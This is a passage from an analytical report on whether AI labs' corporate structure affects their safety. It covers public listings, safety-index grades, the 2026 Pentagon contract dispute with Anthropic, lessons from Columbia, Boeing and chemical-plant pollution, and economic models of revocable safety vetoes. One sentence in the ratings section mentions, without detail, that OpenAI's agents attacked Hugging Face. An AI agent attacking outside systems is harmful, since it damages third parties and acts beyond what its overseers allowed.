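### Selling shares to the public

A public listing would add millions of shareholders who invested to make money. OpenAI was planning to list in 2027 or sooner, according to Not For Private Gain's September 2026 update. Anthropic had begun preparing by December 2025, when the Financial Times reported that the company had hired the law firm Wilson Sonsini to work on a listing that could come as early as 2026.

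At OpenAI, new shareholders would not vote on directors if the Class N shares keep their powers. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that they will, and that the committee's contractual rights will also survive. Any change to the Class N rights would need the foundation's written approval, so the attorneys general would have their 21 days to object. A more gradual danger is that directors who watch the share price daily, and whose employees are paid in shares, become reluctant to halt a launch even when they legally could.

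The effect of a public listing on Anthropic's trust would depend on who ends up with the votes. A listing would spread shares among people who rarely vote, making it hard to assemble a supermajority of all the stock. But it would also let large funds buy voting shares from early investors who had accepted the trust as a condition of investing.

A stock market listing could help safety in one respect, by making it easier for shareholders to enforce the balancing duty. They would need a stake of $2 million, instead of the billions of dollars now required at either lab. An investor worried about a launch could then sue the directors, though the case would still be hard to win.

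## How the labs compare on safety ratings and on the Pentagon's terms

If a lab's corporate form strongly affected its safety practice, labs with the same form should behave alike. One test is the safety grades that outside experts regularly give AI companies. Another is how several large American developers responded in 2026 when the Pentagon asked them to accept much the same contract term. The grades cover more companies, but the Pentagon's demand is the better test because each company had to choose between a limit on its models and an important customer.

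### How the experts grade the labs

The best-known rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, gave seven outside experts evidence on nine companies. The experts gave each company a letter grade in each of six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. The institute converts the grades to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, averages them within each domain, and then averages the six domain scores.

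The governance and accountability domain partly grades corporate form, since its first indicator is whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit. The file describes Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation at length, while the whole entry for Google DeepMind is "For-profit company (part of Google)". Using a high grade in this domain as evidence that independence makes a lab safer would therefore be circular.

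Every domain counts equally, so anyone can recalculate the average without governance. Anthropic's six grades are C+, B-, B-, D+, B and B+, or 2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3 = 15.3, an average of 2.55. Without the B for governance, the other five total 12.3 and average 2.46.

| Company | Form in July 2026 | Published score | Average of six letters | Without governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Independent | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.46 |
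| OpenAI | Independent | 2.28 | 2.10 | 2.12 |
| Google DeepMind | Business unit | 2.01 | 1.95 | 2.00 |
| Meta | Business unit | 1.32 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| Z.ai | Independent | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Part of Alibaba | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| xAI | Division of SpaceX | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek | Independent | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Mistral | Independent | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

The letter averages come out a little below the published scores, probably because each letter stands for the bottom of a range.

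Among the five American labs, the two independents have an average safety rating of 2.33, and the three that are units of larger companies average 1.15. Without the governance domain, the averages are 2.29 and 1.18, so including governance in the ratings explains very little of the gap. The safety frameworks domain also has a governance indicator, but dropping that domain too leaves a gap of about 1.15 points.

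The gap nearly disappears when the Chinese and European companies are included. Excluding governance, the five independents average 1.14 and the four units 1.06. The best and worst companies in the table are both independent. The result depends heavily on how single companies are classified. DeepSeek's founder also runs the hedge fund that financed it, so one could reasonably count DeepSeek as a unit of the fund, which would widen the gap from 0.08 to 0.45.

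Safety ratings differ much more among independent labs and among business units than between the two groups. When governance is excluded, Google DeepMind scores almost four times as high as xAI and only 0.12 below OpenAI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got a C+ in risk assessment, the domain that covers testing. The panel also found that two independent labs (Anthropic and OpenAI) and two business units (Google DeepMind and Meta) had all weakened their promises to pause.

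### What the grades miss

The experts worked mostly from public documents, so a company that does careful work without publicizing it will score badly. On two of the ten information-sharing indicators, companies earn credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement against building superintelligence. The evidence ends on 3 June 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and Google moved its responsibility team. The panel did not grade Microsoft or Amazon.

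xAI offers a before-and-after comparison, because SpaceX bought it between two editions. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December, xAI scored 1.17, and seven months later it scored 0.65. It is tempting to blame the purchase. But the two largest falls, a full grade each, were in governance and in information sharing, and xAI had failed to return the institute's survey for the first time. Current harms, the domain where the scandal over sexualised images belongs, was already an F. The fall is better evidence that xAI stopped answering questions than that its models became more dangerous. That may itself be an effect of the purchase, though nobody has shown it.

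SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in risk management, scores only companies' published safety frameworks. It looks at how each company identifies risks, sets thresholds, reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. Its July 2025 ratings are useful here because xAI was still a separate company then. Anthropic got 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. The two highest-scoring labs and the lowest-scoring one were all independent. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators for its own frameworks domain, so the two ratings are less independent of each other than they look.

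Anthropic and OpenAI lead in both ratings, but there is little reason in either to think that their corporate form put them there. With so few labs, any other trait the two share would fit the scores equally well.

### The Pentagon's demand

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. American defence and intelligence agencies had already been using Anthropic's Claude models through the software company Palantir since November 2024, according to Judge Rita Lin's March 2026 decision, reposted as *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*.

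The dispute began that autumn, when the Pentagon wanted Claude on its internal platform, GenAI.mil, and objected to Anthropic's terms of use, according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models* (2026). Anthropic had loosened those terms for national security customers but kept two bans, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, told his department to add the words "any lawful use" to its AI contracts.

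Under an ordinary usage policy, the developer decides what its customers may not do, but Hegseth's wording lets the customer do whatever the law allows. For example, if an agency bought location records of millions of Americans from a data broker and asked a model to work out who attends which protests, the developer couldn't object under the contract unless a statute forbade it. Anthropic argued that the law had not caught up with what AI makes possible here. The Pentagon answered, in essence, that elected governments decide how to defend the country and a supplier shouldn't have a veto. That is a serious argument, and Anthropic accepts part of it, namely that the Pentagon makes military decisions.

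The confrontation took about ten days, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the court record in *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him until the 27th to accept the Pentagon's terms. Amodei refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for foreign companies. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

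The other developers signed.

| Company | Answer | Limits on use | Who had the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Refused, 26 February 2026 | Kept both bans | Amodei, under Anthropic's board |
| OpenAI | Announced a deal on 28 February | Added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance after a public backlash | Altman, under a board that the foundation appoints |
| Google | Deal confirmed by 1 May | Sought no firm guarantees in public | Pichai, under Alphabet's board |
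| xAI | Agreed to supply Grok | Publicised none | Musk |
| Microsoft and Amazon | Signed classified-use deals | Accepted lawful use | Each company's chief executive, under its board |

The fourth column gives legal authority, which is easier to establish than who argued for what in private. OpenAI's deal is the hardest to classify. The company says its contract, its safety software and a rule that the models run only in the cloud will keep them out of autonomous weapons. The word "intentionally" leaves the surveillance clause open to dispute, but OpenAI did get written terms. Google has said only that it remains committed to a consensus that AI should not be used for surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

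### What happened to Anthropic afterwards

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to bring its challenge in two courts. It filed a petition in the federal appeals court in Washington on 9 March (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*) and also sued in California.

Anthropic won in California. Lin ruled in late August that the Pentagon had punished the company for its speech and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She pointed out that officials had kept negotiating with Anthropic after the designation, which made little sense if they believed it was a saboteur. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

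Anthropic lost in Washington on 25 September, by two votes to one. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks that the contract allowed. The ruling lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude and keep it out of defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing.

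Anthropic has survived all this. In an earlier order, the Washington court called the harm a "relatively contained risk" to one company's finances, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government also did not boycott Anthropic consistently, and by April the National Security Agency was using Mythos Preview, the company's restricted hacking model.

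The refusal was also narrow. Anthropic wanted military customers and had them, and a lab can keep to its two limits while knowing very little about how its system is used within them. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised Anthropic's "questionable military engagements", including a reported link between Claude and an American strike on a school in Iran that killed around 120 children. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that the use would not have crossed Anthropic's limits because a person made the final decision.

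### What corporate form had to do with it

All four companies that build AI inside a larger business signed, and one of the two independents refused. This pattern is weak evidence that corporate form matters, because if form had no influence and exactly one of the six was going to refuse, there was still a two-in-six chance that it would be an independent.

The argument that corporate status matters depends less on how many labs refused the Pentagon's terms than on which labs were able to refuse. Google DeepMind can't sign a contract in its own name, so the decision belonged to Google. Google and Amazon are two of Anthropic's biggest investors and suppliers, and both accepted terms that Anthropic turned down. If either had owned Anthropic as Google owns DeepMind, the parent could have signed even if Amodei objected.

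Anthropic's trust probably had little to do with the company's refusal of the Pentagon's terms, because the trust's appointees became a majority of the board only in April, two months later. OpenAI's directors have to disregard profit on safety issues, but it is unclear whether a military contract counts as a safety issue.

### What Google's staff could do

In April 2026, more than 580 Google employees, many of them at DeepMind, signed an open letter urging Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, not to deepen the company's work with the Pentagon. Writing to Pichai rather than to DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, was realistic because DeepMind belongs to Google. Within about a week, reports confirmed the deal to run Gemini on classified networks.

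A similar letter had worked in 2018. Between 3,100 and 4,600 employees, depending on the count, asked Google to leave Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, and at least a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and published its list of banned uses, which it deleted in 2025. Google's corporate form was the same both times, so it can't explain why one letter worked and the other failed. But Google had less to lose in 2018, because Maven was worth less than $10 million. Managers had also become less tolerant of protest since then. In 2024 Google dismissed more than 50 people after demonstrations against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with the Israeli government.

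The signatories were also a small minority, about 0.3% of a workforce of roughly 190,000. Even if all of them had worked at Google DeepMind, they would have been less than a tenth of its staff. When OpenAI's staff forced the board to take Altman back in 2023, about nine in ten had signed the letter demanding it, and they had another employer they could join together.

Alex Turner resigned over the contract, a decision no manager could overrule, but the resignation did not change the deal and left the unit with one fewer safety researcher. Staying to protest also carries risks. An engineer of Palestinian heritage has told a British employment tribunal that Google dismissed him unfairly after he protested against its military work for Israel. Google disputes his account and denies that it fired him for his opinions.

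The London union drive could give such people some protection, even without Google's voluntary recognition. British law lets a union with enough support ask the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body, to impose recognition, but the employer then has to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays. Strikes are lawful only in a dispute about matters such as working conditions or the allocation of work, so a strike simply to cancel a Pentagon contract would be hard to defend legally. A strike for individuals' right to decline military projects would be easier to defend, because it concerns their own duties.

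Corporate form also complicates union recognition, because the union has to seek it from whichever Alphabet company legally employs the staff. Google could argue that the bargaining group should include staff who have never worked on AI.

### Contracts, revenue and founders' beliefs

Existing government business explains the four large companies' answers at least as well as their corporate form does. Google, Amazon and Microsoft, along with Oracle, share a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, and SpaceX launches military satellites. If Hegseth had put the same label on Google, it could have lost much more than Gemini sales. This explanation overlaps with corporate form, because a lab inside a large company takes on the parent's customers and its reasons not to offend them. DeepMind, for example, had no Pentagon business to protect when it was a start-up.

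Contracts don't explain why OpenAI and Anthropic responded differently to the Pentagon's terms. Each had an award of up to $200 million, and Anthropic had more classified work to lose. But the Pentagon was asking Anthropic to give up limits in an existing relationship, while OpenAI was negotiating to get onto classified networks. The six answers also weren't independent of one another. OpenAI announced its deal two days after Anthropic refused, and by the time Google's became public, everyone had seen the consequences of refusing.

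A company that sells mainly to businesses can afford to lose one government customer, and publicly refusing the Pentagon's terms may even win it customers who like a supplier with principles. But designation also threatened Anthropic's sales to every defence contractor, so refusing as a marketing tactic would have been very risky.

That leaves the beliefs of the people in charge, which fit the split best.

 

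Anthropic says it had previously given up several hundred million dollars in revenue on security grounds by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei and Altman ran labs with similar corporate structures but responded differently when they faced the same demand in the same week.

A person's beliefs affect a lab's decisions only if that person has the power to act on them. Even if Hassabis had still supported the 2014 weapons ban and wanted to refuse the Pentagon, Pichai could have signed without his agreement.

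## Evidence from aviation, spaceflight and chemical plants

Older hazardous industries offer more evidence on corporate structure than the few frontier labs can, because investigators have studied their accidents in detail and regulators have recorded their emissions. This evidence mostly supports the claim that safety staff need a reporting line (the chain of managers who set a team's budget, tasks and promotions) outside the programme they check, though a new reporting line achieves little by itself. The best available study gives reason to doubt another claim, that a separate company takes more care than a part of a larger one.

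### Safety staff on the shuttle programme's budget

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up during its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA's organisation had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

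Part of the problem was that the shuttle programme paid for its own safety checks. NASA's space centres employed the safety staff, but the programme "bought" their services and decided how much checking it wanted. The programme's manager had a safety staff of one. At Johnson Space Center in Houston, one official represented the centre, the programme and NASA headquarters, and ran a pre-launch safety review that partly assessed his own work.

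NASA had received several warnings that its safety offices lacked independence. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission recommended a safety office with "direct authority" over safety throughout the agency. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, NASA created the office but withheld that authority, and each centre kept its own safety organisation. In 1990 government auditors pointed out that the centres' safety offices got most of their money from the activities they were supposed to oversee. NASA still had not changed this funding arrangement when the shuttle Columbia was lost.

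During Columbia's last flight, engineers asked for photographs of the wing to judge the damage. Managers refused, so the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that might have shown it. The safety staff in the relevant meetings said very little.

The board blamed this silence on the safety organisation's lack of resources and capability independent of the programme. The effect of funding alone is hard to tell, because the safety staff also couldn't do detailed analyses of their own. The programme's engineers therefore nearly always knew more in any argument. Secure salaries might not have made safety officers more willing to speak up if they still had no data.

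A reorganisation had also weakened the analysis. A Boeing team in California used to run the computer model that estimated damage from debris, but the work had recently moved to Houston. In October 2002 the shuttle programme predicted that moving Boeing's work would increase the risk to flights until the end of 2003, because few experienced engineers were willing to relocate. Columbia's flight was the first on which the Houston engineers worked without guidance from California. They applied the model to a piece of foam 400 times larger than the objects it was designed for, and nobody asked the California team for help.

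### A technical authority with its own budget

The board recommended that NASA set up an independent Technical Engineering Authority. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for the shuttle's costs or schedule. Its powers would include:

- setting the shuttle's technical standards, and being the only body that could waive them
- deciding which events counted as anomalies
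- analysing hazards across the whole shuttle
- verifying independently that a shuttle was ready to launch

The board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own money and direct command of the shuttle's safety staff.

The power over waivers was probably the most important of these. NASA listed 4,222 components whose failure could destroy a shuttle and its crew, and it had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," Stephen Turcotte, a board member, said in Warwick's report for the trade magazine FlightGlobal.

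In the pathogen example, the head of safety has to persuade someone to grant a six-week delay. If the lab had a technical authority that owned the limit on pathogen help, the product team would need a waiver from it to launch.

The board based its proposal partly on organisations with better records. The US Navy's reactor programme, which separates the people responsible for technical requirements from those who manage costs and schedules, had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks US Air Force launches, reported that 2.9% of these launches failed, compared with 14.6% in the commercial sector.

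These comparisons are suggestive but crude. The Air Force may simply have bought better rockets. The Navy also trained its staff on past accidents, including Challenger, and kept each director of the reactor programme in office for at least eight years, so its record can't be credited to one feature of its structure. The board chose these organisations because they had succeeded, and did not compare them with any that had an independent authority but still failed.

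NASA's follow-up review also found that its safety and engineering organisations "lack authority and independence". According to BTW Media, the agency then created independent engineering capacity and resumed flights in July 2005, when an outside task group judged that it had met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations due before the next launch. The shuttle Discovery shed another large piece of foam on the July flight, and NASA paused flights again to redesign the tank.

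The shuttle flew 22 times after Columbia without losing another crew. This is weak evidence that the reforms worked, because two of the first 113 flights had ended in the loss of the crew, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was about two in three.

### Boeing's engineers after the 737 MAX crashes

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. At the time, Boeing's engineers reported up through business units such as Commercial Airplanes, the company confirmed to FlightGlobal. An engineer who doubted a design therefore ultimately reported to the executive responsible for delivering the aircraft.

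In September 2019 Boeing announced that its board had recommended that all engineers report to the chief engineer, who reports to the chief executive (Boeing, 2019). Five days later Boeing said it was creating a company-wide safety organisation. Its head, Beth Pasztor, would report jointly to the chief engineer and to a new safety committee of the board of directors. On paper this was a good solution to the conflict between access and independence. Engineers would keep working on the aircraft they knew but would no longer report to the business units, and the head of safety could go straight to the directors.

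Boeing also employs more than 1,000 people who approve designs and inspect aircraft on behalf of the FAA, the American aviation regulator. Boeing pays them, but they must do this work independently of the company. In 2021 Boeing separated the organisation that administers them from its design engineers and business units.

Congress ordered an outside review of how well this system was working. The experts read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and conducted over 250 interviews. The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*, published in February 2024, found that the restructuring had reduced opportunities to interfere with the FAA's delegates or retaliate against them. But Boeing could still retaliate, particularly through salaries and furlough rankings.

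Some of the engineers had barely dealt with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. Boeing's written procedures still described the old structure. An engineer's company supervisor, who had authority over the engineer's pay and career, could also take part in the yearly audit of the engineer's work for the FAA. Some delegates said their leaders had treated them differently or their assignments had changed without their asking.

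Independence also made some engineers hesitant to talk to the delegates about compliance, because a heated conversation could look like interference. The panel worried that this was hampering the design work.

The chief engineer's office was still part of a company that sold aircraft. The panel calculated that product safety made up only about 4% of Boeing's annual incentive award for 2022. Moving engineers under a different executive helps less if both executives' bonuses depend mainly on the same financial results.

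The panel relied mostly on interviews and surveys, and didn't count cases of retaliation before and after the change. It asked Boeing for measurements of whether the reforms were working, but the company supplied none. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on the findings, a speaker accepted that the restructuring had reduced the opportunity for retaliation but said that interference was still occurring. The FAA's statement on the panel's work, *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations.

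### Pollution by subsidiaries whose parents won't have to pay

A subsidiary has its own directors, who could in theory refuse to take a risk that the parent wants. But the parent, like other shareholders, normally has limited liability, so it can lose what it invested but doesn't have to pay the subsidiary's debts. The parent therefore keeps the profits if a risk goes well and may avoid paying for much of the damage if it goes badly.

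Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, measured how limiting parent companies' liability for their subsidiaries affects pollution. They used a 1998 US Supreme Court decision, *United States v. Bestfoods*, which made it harder to charge parents for cleaning up the toxic sites of insolvent subsidiaries. Before the decision, federal appeals courts in some regions could hold a parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary, or merely had the power to, while courts elsewhere already used a narrower test. The decision therefore gave parents new protection in about half the country and changed little in the rest.

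Akey and Appel compared plants in the two groups of regions from 1994 to 2003, using the pounds of each toxic chemical that the plants reported to the Environmental Protection Agency. They focused on ground pollution, the main target of the cleanup law. The data covered 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each.

The method, difference-in-differences, compares the change over time at plants in the affected regions with the change at plants in the comparison regions. For example, if pollution rose by 3% in the affected regions and fell by 4% in the comparison regions, the estimated effect of the decision would be an increase of 7 percentage points. The main calculations also compared plants with the same parent company in the same year, so a parent's new management or poor finances could not easily explain the gap.

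Ground pollution rose by 5% to 9% at the affected subsidiaries relative to the comparison group, and by about 17% at those with publicly traded parents. Plants without a parent company showed no detectable change. This helps rule out a regional boom or a change in local attitudes, which would probably have affected those plants too.

Output and employment at the affected plants hardly changed, but the plants did 15% to 17% less of the work that prevents pollution during production, such as modifying equipment. The increase in pollution was concentrated in subsidiaries that were slow to pay their bills, and parent companies avoid cleanup costs only when a subsidiary can't pay.

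A parent might spend less on safety if it can lose only its subsidiary's assets. Cleaning up one of the worst sites costs $43 million on average. Suppose that a subsidiary has $20 million in assets and that new equipment costing $3 million would reduce the chance of such a cleanup by ten percentage points. If the parent has to pay the whole bill, the equipment saves it $4.3 million on average and is worth buying. The average saving falls to $2 million if the parent can lose only the subsidiary's $20 million, which is less than the price of the equipment, so the parent does better by not buying it.

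Akey and Appel's study gives a reason why subsidiaries might pollute more than business units. A business unit's debts are the company's own, whereas the parents in the study gained protection from their subsidiaries' liabilities and could still appoint the subsidiaries' directors and approve their spending. The study compared subsidiaries under different liability rules, so it doesn't directly show whether subsidiaries pollute more than business units.

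Lee and Bansal (2024), in *Sweeping it under the rug*, studied 7,400 sites belonging to the 67 largest American chemical groups and found that the groups tended to put their most polluting work in subsidiaries far below the parent. The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* reports that each extra corporate layer was associated with 39% higher toxic emissions. If companies deliberately place dirty plants lower down, as Lee and Bansal argue, this pattern would appear without any plant changing how it operated, so it doesn't show that adding a layer makes a plant dirtier.

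### What carries over to AI labs

The lesson about funding carries over to AI most easily, because it depends on how people respond to the managers who pay them and hardly on the technology. When Google moved its responsibility team out of Google DeepMind, it took the testers' pay and promotions away from the managers who launch Gemini, as the Columbia board would have wanted. But the board also wanted safety checkers to have their own analysts and control over waivers. NASA's headquarters safety office signed the certificate of readiness before every flight, but this added little assurance because the office relied on analysis from the shuttle programme.

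Shuttle engineers also had a much better idea of what could go wrong than AI labs do. NASA tracked 5,396 hazards, including debris strikes. An AI lab can list dangerous uses, such as making pathogens, but it can't list every prompt or combination of tools that might lead a model to help. A technical authority at a lab would have to set standards before anyone knew which measurements predict harm. It would need its own researchers, and it would still miss things. Listing hazards isn't enough either. Before the Columbia accident, managers had watched foam hit shuttles for 22 years and had come to treat it as a maintenance issue.

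A regulator backs Boeing's internal approvers and SpaceX's rocket engineers, but not testers at American AI labs. Boeing can't sell a new airliner until the FAA certifies the design, so an approver who refuses to sign can delay the aircraft. But FAA staff told the expert panel that, in some cases, FAA managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the agency's oversight team and Boeing's approvers without consulting either.

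The pollution study applies less directly to AI. If a Gemini model caused a disaster, customers would blame Google whichever Alphabet company had released it, so using a subsidiary would do little to protect the parent's reputation. The damage could also be more than an independent lab is worth. If a lab worth $100 billion caused $500 billion of damage, its shareholders could lose at most $100 billion, but a company worth $3 trillion whose business unit caused the same damage could have to pay for all of it. On this reasoning, a business unit of a very rich company has the strongest financial motive to be careful, if a court would make the company pay.

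Nobody can yet test this on AI labs as Akey and Appel did on chemical plants. They had data on thousands of companies, a court decision that affected only some of them, and the pounds of emissions reported each year. The plants reported their own emissions, but the law punished false reports, not high emissions, so a plant had little to gain from lying. AI labs have no common yearly measure of the harm their models do, and the catastrophes that their safety frameworks are meant to prevent will hopefully never be common enough for statistical analysis.

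## Why a parent company can take back a promised veto

DeepMind closed the review panel for its health division when the work moved to Google, and Google deleted its list of banned uses seven years after publishing it. Neither company had to act in bad faith to do this. According to economists who study how firms divide up decisions, a boss's promise not to interfere lasts only while the boss would lose more than they gain by breaking it. As a product grows, the company gives up more by keeping a promise to let someone hold the product back.

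### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes the right to make a decision (formal authority) from effective control over it (real authority). In this theory, a boss and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is worth doing. A boss who finds out picks the project she likes best. A boss who doesn't will approve whatever the subordinate recommends if their interests are similar enough, because choosing blindly could be worse. In that case, the subordinate has real authority over the decision without formal authority.

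In much of what happens inside a large AI company, the boss has the formal right to decide but relies on a subordinate who knows more. Pichai can overrule the head of Google DeepMind on any launch, but he can't personally check whether a filter against questions about pathogens needs two weeks of work or six. Aghion and Tirole call the subordinate's effective control over decisions "real authority", and it grows when the boss has too many people to supervise or a decision is too urgent to investigate. Both conditions are likely at Google two weeks before a launch. Hassabis was relying on real authority when he argued that influence protects safety better than a board does.

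A subordinate who can be overruled loses his real authority once his boss learns enough to disagree, and if he expects that, he has less reason to investigate. Suppose the boss learns enough to choose a project half the time, and her favourite is worth $50 to him while his own is worth $100. If she can overrule him, his research changes the outcome only when she has learned nothing, so it is worth $50 to him on average. If he has the final say, his research gets him $100 instead of the $25 he could expect from her suggestions, a gain of $75. By the same logic, testers who know their results can stop a launch have more reason to look for problems.

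Who has the right to decide also affects what people tell their boss. In the theory, a subordinate can gain by keeping the boss uninformed if their aims differ a lot. A head of safety who expects the chief executive to launch anyway might describe the pathogen result as a technical fault that needs six weeks to fix. The same person could report everything if they had a secure veto. But if the two want nearly the same thing, a subordinate may share more than someone independent would.

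Aghion and Tirole expect bosses to delegate decisions that matter little to them and to keep those in fields they know well. Companies commonly let divisions handle purchasing and manufacturing, while headquarters keeps decisions that affect the whole firm's image or strategy. Releasing a flagship AI model is one of these. Google's behaviour fits the prediction, since it readily promised DeepMind autonomy in research but never gave it a secure veto over releases.

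### Decision rights on loan

*Informal Authority in Organizations* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1999) starts from the stricter premise that inside an organisation "the boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision". Formal authority therefore stays at the top, and the boss can take back any decision delegated to a subordinate. The boss can still promise not to interfere. Economists call such a promise a relational contract, an understanding that no court enforces and that both sides keep because they want the relationship to continue.

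A parent company can take back a veto it promised to a business unit because the unit cannot sue its parent. A subsidiary is in nearly the same position if the parent can replace its directors. OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trust are different because no chief executive can dismiss their members. For those two bodies, the question is how difficult it would be to get around them.

### How expensive a delay the parent will accept

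A simple calculation shows when a parent company keeps its promise to let a unit veto releases. If the unit refuses to launch a model and the parent launches it anyway, the parent gains G once, the profit that the delay would have cost. It then loses V every quarter, starting with the next one, because some researchers leave, recruits ask for more money, and the remaining staff are less open with management.

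Money lost later counts for less than money gained now. If a dollar next quarter is worth d dollars today, the future losses add up to dV + d²V + d³V and so on, which equals dV/(1 − d). The parent keeps its word if G is no larger than this total.

If V is $50 million and d is 0.95, the limit is 0.95 × 50 / 0.05, or $950 million. Suppose the head of safety asks for six weeks to fix a model that would bring in $50 million a week. The delay costs $300 million, which is below the limit, so the parent respects the veto. A few years later the same unit asks for another six weeks, but its models now earn about $333 million a week. This delay costs about $2 billion, which is above the limit, so the parent overrides the veto, even though its managers may care about safety as much as before.

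Aghion and Tirole describe similar behaviour in bosses who want a reputation for restraint. These bosses let small disagreements go and overrule subordinates only "in important matters". That is sensible for most purposes, but a safety veto is of little use if the parent company respects it for minor products and overrides it for the flagship.

The result depends heavily on d. A company that discounts future money by 10% a year has a d of about 0.976 per quarter. d falls to 0.95 if there is also about a one-in-ten chance each year that the arrangement will end anyway, say because of a new chief executive or a reorganisation. The parent then has less to lose by breaking its promise, because the promise probably wouldn't have lasted.

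| Chance each year that the arrangement ends anyway | d per quarter | Most expensive delay the parent accepts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.976 | Just over $2 billion |
| About 1 in 10 | 0.950 | $950 million |
| 1 in 3 | 0.882 | About $375 million |
| 1 in 2 | 0.821 | About $230 million |

In the last row, the parent would override even the $300 million delay. Google moved responsibility staff three times in under three years, so a promise to one of those teams would probably belong near the bottom of the table.

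V is the hardest number to estimate. It is large when researchers can easily leave for a competitor, as they can in AI. Nolan reported that by August 2026 Google had lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and John Jumper, a Nobel laureate, to Anthropic, though neither exit is known to have been about safety. V shrinks once the people most likely to resign over a broken promise have gone. It also depends on staff noticing the broken promise, so a parent may avoid most of the loss by calling a launch a "preview" or quietly changing which test result counts as dangerous.

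The unit may not know V either. Halac, in *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships*, gives the example of a union that can't tell how much a firm values its workers. The firm wouldn't care about its reputation with them if it planned to close the factory and start again elsewhere, and it might be planning to. DeepMind's founders had a similar problem. Google also had Google Brain, so they could only guess how much their departure would hurt the company. Such a unit may learn the limit of its veto only when the parent overrides it.

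One response is for the parent to promise a more limited veto. *Relational delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2007) studies bosses who can commit themselves only partly. If the boss and the subordinate disagree only slightly, it is best to let the subordinate decide freely up to some threshold. A parent could apply this by letting its unit decide on delays costing up to $950 million and sending more expensive ones to the parent's board. The unit would at least know which decisions it controlled. But the most capable models are likely to be both the most profitable and the most dangerous, so decisions about delaying them would go to the board.

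### Adding a legal cost

A veto written into a company's charter is harder to override than a spoken promise, because the parent may have to fight a lawsuit, buy out other shareholders or wait months for a vote. If overriding the veto costs the parent K, the limit rises to dV/(1 − d) + K. If K is $500 million, the parent in the example would accept delays costing up to $1.45 billion, but it would still override the veto to avoid losing $2 billion.

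Aghion and Tirole call this kind of arrangement contingent delegation, and compare it to impeaching a president or taking over a company. The person at the top can be removed, but the cost is high enough that removal is worthwhile only in serious cases. They add that part of the cost can be a payment to whoever loses control, such as a golden parachute for a departing manager. This is a problem for a safety veto, because a rich enough parent can buy the veto if its holders can accept money to give it up.

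Anthropic's trustees would be harder to buy out, since they may not have a financial stake in the company. The two attorneys general who must get advance notice of changes to OpenAI's safeguards would also be harder to buy out. But K is never infinite, because an investor that can't buy or dismiss anyone can still refuse to supply money or chips.

In their talks with Google, DeepMind's founders asked it to accept a large K while G grew every year, and Google refused. In OpenAI's 2023 crisis, the directors had the formal right to dismiss Altman, but the staff's threat to leave for Microsoft made that right too damaging to use.

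### Why managers may undervalue the promise

The calculation treats the parent as a single person who weighs G and V correctly. Real companies leave the decision to executives whose pay usually depends partly on measurable results.

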